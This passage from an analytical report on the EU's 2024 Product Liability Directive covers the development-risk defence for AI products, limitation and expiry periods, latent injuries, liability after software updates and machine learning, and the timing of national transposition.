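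The patient should probably win. Lawmakers extended the period because makers of digital products can still repair them after the sale, and a maker that ignores published research for a year can hardly claim that the risk was unknowable. But no court can have decided the point yet, since the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The maker's case would also be weaker if it had substantially modified the tool in early 2029. Under recital 40, the modified tool would count as newly put on the market then, after the paper had appeared.

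### Unexpected behaviour

If the patient had been injured in early 2028, before the paper appeared, all three readings would favour the maker. Her best remaining argument would be recital 32, under which makers who build a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour injures someone.

The recital fits badly with the defence. It concerns an earlier step, in which courts decide whether a product is defective. As a recital, it can guide how courts interpret the defence but cannot remove it. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the draft law, argues for one such interpretation, in which the unpredictability of AI systems cannot support the defence because everyone knows about that risk.

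This works only if the court describes the defect in general terms. If the defect is that the tool sometimes behaves unexpectedly, researchers knew about it long before 2027, but if it is that the tool overlooks tumours when two particular distortions coincide, nobody knew until 2028. The new Directive does not specify how precisely courts must describe a defect. A general description suits a system that keeps learning after it is sold, because its maker chose to sell something whose later behaviour it could not fully foresee. It suits a fixed model less well, because almost any complex product can fail in some unexpected way, so the defence would rarely apply.

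Izquierdo Grau also argues that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because they are based on data from the whole fleet. This is less convincing, because a system can learn from millions of journeys and still, in a rare situation, do something none of its engineers expected.

### Whether the defence is justified

Recital 52 justifies the defence as a fair division of risk. CMS summarises the more practical reasons given by governments that want to keep it. Denmark's Ministry of Justice thinks the defence strikes the right balance between consumer rights and innovation. The report behind Sweden's draft law argues mainly that the defence keeps insurance costs stable, so that companies can spend more on research. It warns that without the defence, high-tech companies might, in the worst case, struggle to insure themselves against unknown risks.

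The working group that prepared Finland's draft considered the same arguments and rejected them. It found the evidence about innovation uncertain. Finnish experience did not suggest that insurers would refuse to cover unknown risks, or that small companies would have to leave risky fields. The group objected mainly that the defence can leave consumers with no compensation in the most unexpected cases.

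Scholars disagree about AI in particular. Izquierdo Grau would abolish the defence for AI products or interpret it very narrowly. He cites Borghetti and Machnikowski as opponents of using it to excuse algorithms' unpredictable decisions. He also quotes Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, who expected the defence to play a key role for self-driving vehicles despite its very strict requirements.

Finland's experience is the best evidence here, because the other side offers only the Swedish report's description of what might happen in the worst case. But Finland is a small market, and a manufacturer that sells across Europe may insure itself on the assumption that the defence is available almost everywhere. According to the Swedish report, a national insurance scheme covers over 99% of the medicines sold in Sweden, including their development risks. So insurance against unknown risks is possible,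 at least where an industry shares the cost.

The defence may rarely matter. In a 2004 study for the Commission, *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, the Italian research foundation Fondazione Rosselli found that use of the defence in Europe was "still rather limited". This weakens both sides' predictions, because a defence that rarely succeeds has little effect on companies' costs or victims' compensation. But the study is more than twenty years old and predates software clearly counting as a product.

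The few people who lose because of the defence will probably get no compensation. They could still sue under ordinary fault-based law, but a company that could not have discovered a defect is unlikely to have been careless in missing it. Article 8(5) allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation funds for victims when nobody is liable, preferably without public money.

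## How long makers stay liable, and which products are covered

A maker stops being liable after a time, even if it has no defence. An injured person must sue within both a limitation period, which depends on what the person knows, and an expiry period, which depends on the age of the product. Whether the new Directive applies depends on when the product reached the market.

### Three years from knowledge

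Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives an injured person three years to start court proceedings. The period begins only when the person knows, or should reasonably know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. If an e-bike battery catches fire in May, investigators trace the fire to faulty charging software in October, and the owner learns the importer's name in January, the three years run from January.

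The words "should reasonably" mean that people can be treated as knowing something obvious that they overlooked. An owner who left a recall letter unopened, for example, could hardly claim not to have known about the defect. National law still decides what pauses or interrupts the limitation period, such as settlement talks in some countries.

The 1985 Directive had the same three-year rule. No institution tried to change the rule, and by 7 December 2023 negotiators had marked it as agreed.

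### Ten years, or 25 for latent injuries

Under Article 17, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market or entered service, regardless of what the victim knew. Someone injured by a machine in its eleventh year therefore has no claim under the new Directive. Recital 57 explains that liability with no time limit would be unreasonable because products age and safety standards rise.

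Starting proceedings within the ten years preserves the claim, however long the case takes. Another victim's lawsuit does not preserve it, because the article requires "that injured person" to have sued. Whether suing the importer also preserves a claim against the manufacturer is less clear. The article requires only proceedings against "an economic operator that can be held liable", which suggests that it does, but suing both would be safer.

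The 1985 Directive set the same ten years without exception. The new Directive allows 25 years if a personal injury was latent, meaning that it stayed hidden, and the victim could not sue in time for that reason. The negotiating table of 7 December, from the Council of the European Union (2023), shows how far apart the institutions were:

| | Limit for latent injuries |
|---|---|
| 1985 Directive | 10 years (no exception) |
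| Commission | 15 years |
| Council | 20 years |
| Parliament | 30 years, if the victim had exercised "all due care" |
| New Directive | 25 years |

The final period is halfway between the shorter one in the Council's mandate and the longer one in Parliament's. Parliament gave up its "due care" condition, which would have let defendants argue that a victim should have seen a doctor sooner.

The exception does not cover damage to property or data, so a homeowner could not use it if a slowly corroding part set fire to the house in the twelfth year. Under Recital 57, there should also be medical evidence that the symptoms were slow to emerge.

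### Illnesses that keep getting worse

Some illnesses appear early but worsen for years. The Court of Justice ruled on such a case under the 1985 Directive, *Sanofi Pasteur*, on 26 March 2026. A French employee, LF, received a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and polio in March 2003 and had persistent ailments from 2004. Doctors diagnosed a muscle disease in 2008. In 2016 an expert found that her condition had stabilised but could not conclude that the vaccine had caused it. She sued in 2020.

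According to a press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025), Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the judges, had proposed that the three years start only once such an illness stabilises. She argued that patients cannot assess their full loss before then, and that an earlier start would deter them from suing or force them to sue piecemeal. She also thought that applying the ten-year limit to patients whose illness was still developing violated their right to an effective remedy under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

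The judges rejected both proposals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026), the three years run from when the patient knew, or should have known, of damage that had "definitively become apparent", regardless of how it developed later. The judges upheld the ten-year limit because a patient can sue once the illness appears, and suing interrupts the ten years. In *When does the Clock Start?*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald notes a practical objection to Medina's test: an illness may never stabilise, or may do so only when the patient dies.

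That objection is strong, but the ruling only partly addresses Medina's concern about piecemeal claims. The judges said victims could seek more money if their condition worsened, but left it to member states to provide a procedure for this. Without one, a patient has to estimate decades of future losses soon after diagnosis.

LF may still have a claim based on fault. The judges confirmed that victims can sue under ordinary national law for wrongful conduct linked to a lack of safety, for example if a producer knew its product was unsafe and failed to withdraw it.

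The ruling will probably guide courts under the new Directive too, since Article 16 keeps the same test of awareness. The 25-year period would not have helped LF, who was diagnosed five years after the injection. It helps people whose illness stays hidden, but not those who can see an illness developing and wait to learn how severe it will become.

The judges declined to apply *Howald Moor*, a 2014 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, because LF's illness was progressive. McCann FitzGerald reads *Howald Moor* as requiring courts to take latency into account. Someone with a latent illness from a product sold in 2020, which is too old for the 25-year exception, might therefore still challenge the ten-year limit.

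### Modifications, updates and machine learning

A substantial modification starts a new expiry period, because the law treats the result as essentially a new product. Article 4(18) relies on product safety law to define such a modification. If that law sets no threshold, the change must meet both of these conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
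- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Recital 39 describes a looser test, under which a change in the risk profile alone would be enough, but the article prevails.

Under recital 58, updates that do not meet this test do not affect the original product's expiry period. This is sensible, because otherwise every monthly security patch would add to the maker's liability, and the maker could limit it only by ending support for the product.

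Parliament had proposed a more complicated rule. Under its mandate, the ten years would run from the last update if that update caused the damage, or from the date when a necessary safety update should have appeared. Ordinary updates, however, would not restart the period. These provisions are compatible only if a faulty update had its own ten-year period and did not extend liability for the rest of the product. The final text keeps only the provision on ordinary updates, in the recital.

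This can leave victims with little time to sue. If a faulty update reaches a nine-year-old car, a passenger injured by it has to sue within about a year of the update. The passenger could argue that the update, as software, is itself a product with its own expiry period. Recital 58 protects only the period "that applies to the original product", which leaves room for this argument, but the removal of Parliament's wording counts against it.

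An AI system that keeps learning can change without anyone selling or installing anything. Recital 40, in the text from the European Parliament and Council of the EU, therefore provides that if continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the new liability period starts when the modification "is actually made". That date may be hard to identify, because a system can change in thousands of small steps, none substantial alone, and the recital does not explain when their combined effect becomes substantial.

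The maker can also argue that it foresaw the learning in its initial risk assessment, so no substantial modification took place. This is fair if the assessment described the particular change and its risks. If a general warning that "the system may evolve" were enough, makers could avoid a new liability period too easily.

If an outside company makes the modification, it becomes liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts it did not affect. Someone injured by one of those parts may have nobody to sue if the original maker's ten years are over. Article 17 does not specify whether the new period also applies to the original maker.

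### An example: the ultraviolet lamp

Suppose a company makes an ultraviolet lamp that treats a skin disease and uses software to set the dose. The company supplies the lamp to a shop in January 2027, and a patient buys it two weeks later.

| Date | Event | End of the expiry period |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The maker supplies the lamp to the shop | January 2037 |
| March 2029 | An ordinary update corrects the display | January 2037 |
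| June 2032 | An update that the maker had not foreseen lets the lamp treat another disease, at riskier doses | June 2042 |
| 2032–2034 | A defect in the new software exposes the patient to too much ultraviolet light | June 2042 |
| September 2046 | Doctors find a tumour that had been slow to emerge | June 2057 |
| February 2048 | The patient learns that the software was defective | June 2057, but she must sue by February 2051 |

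The expiry period starts when the lamp is supplied to the shop, because "placing on the market" means the first supply for distribution or use. If the lamp had spent two years in the shop, the patient would have had only eight years left when she bought it.

Both deadlines apply at the same time, so if she had learned of the defect only in January 2057, she would have had about five months to sue instead of three years. If the original software had caused the injury before the June 2032 update, the 25 years would have run from January 2027 to January 2052.

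She must still prove her case, which may be difficult so long after the treatment. The maker may no longer have the dosing records, or may no longer exist.

### Old products and new ones

The new Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The version published in 2024 used "after 9 December" but ended the 1985 Directive's coverage for products from 9 December onwards, so neither law would have covered a product first sold that day. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2026), a correction notice from April, treated this as an obvious error in every language version.

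The date a product reached the market determines which rules apply, not the date of the accident. If a toaster that reached the market on 1 December 2026 burns a kitchen in 2030, the 1985 rules apply, including the old threshold for property damage. The new rules apply to an identical toaster supplied two weeks later. Courts will need both sets of rules until at least the end of 2036.

The Commission and Parliament wanted the new rules to replace the old ones 12 months after the Directive entered into force, while the Council wanted 30 months. The final text set 24 months, so the old rules cover an extra year of products compared with Parliament's plan.

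### Software already on sale

A company may supply the same program for years while constantly changing it, whereas a toaster reaches the market once. Suppose the maker of an app that calculates insulin doses launched it in 2024 and updates it every month. A new user installs it in March 2027, and a defect in it causes an injury.

Article 4(8) refers to "the first making available of a product" but does not specify what counts as the product in such a case. If it is the app as a whole, it reached the market in 2024 and the 1985 Directive applies. If it is the user's copy, it reached the market in 2027 and the new Directive applies. A court might also treat the particular version as the product. The choice could decide the claim, because it was unclear whether the old law covered software.

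Treating each copy as a separate product is the better reading. Article 17 refers to "the defective product which caused the damage", which suggests an individual item. If all copies counted as one product, a company could keep new customers under the old law for years by never replacing the app. But this reading does not work well for software used through a website, because nobody receives a copy.

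If the maker rebuilds the app around a new AI model in 2027 and the change qualifies as a substantial modification, the rebuilt app counts as a new product under recital 39. Even people who installed the app in 2025 could then rely on the new Directive. Ordinary monthly updates would probably not have this effect.

### National laws and late starts

Member states must write the new Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted how far they had got, in Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026):

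| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of those with drafts, and aimed to adopt their laws in the autumn. Sweden will be slightly late. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), its parliament's civil affairs committee backed the new law in November, a vote is planned for 25 November, and the proposed start date is 1 January 2027.

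A late start matters because, under settled EU case law, people cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the new national law takes effect, victims have to rely on the old one, which courts must interpret in line with the new Directive as far as they can. A judge might therefore be able to treat software as a product where the old law is vague, but could not ignore an explicit threshold. Victims who lose money as a result may be able to sue the state, but that is slower and less certain.

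Sweden's delay of about three weeks could affect injury claims for years. If its new law covers only products that reach the market from 1 January 2027, a lamp supplied on 20 December 2026 could stay under the old rules permanently, even if it injures someone in 2035. In countries that take another year, the same problem would affect a year's worth of products.

The Commission can take legal action against governments that miss a directive's deadline. It did so in September over several other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). It sent formal letters to 18 countries over electricity market rules alone and gave governments two months to respond. This may speed up national laws, but it does not compensate anyone injured in the meantime.

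The Commission must publish its first evaluation of the new Directive by 9 December 2030, and further ones every five years. Each must cover the costs and benefits of transposing the Directive into national law, the availability of insurance and a comparison with countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. The 25-year limit cannot help anyone until December 2036, when the first products covered will be ten years old, so the first evaluation that could include a claim relying on it is due in 2040.
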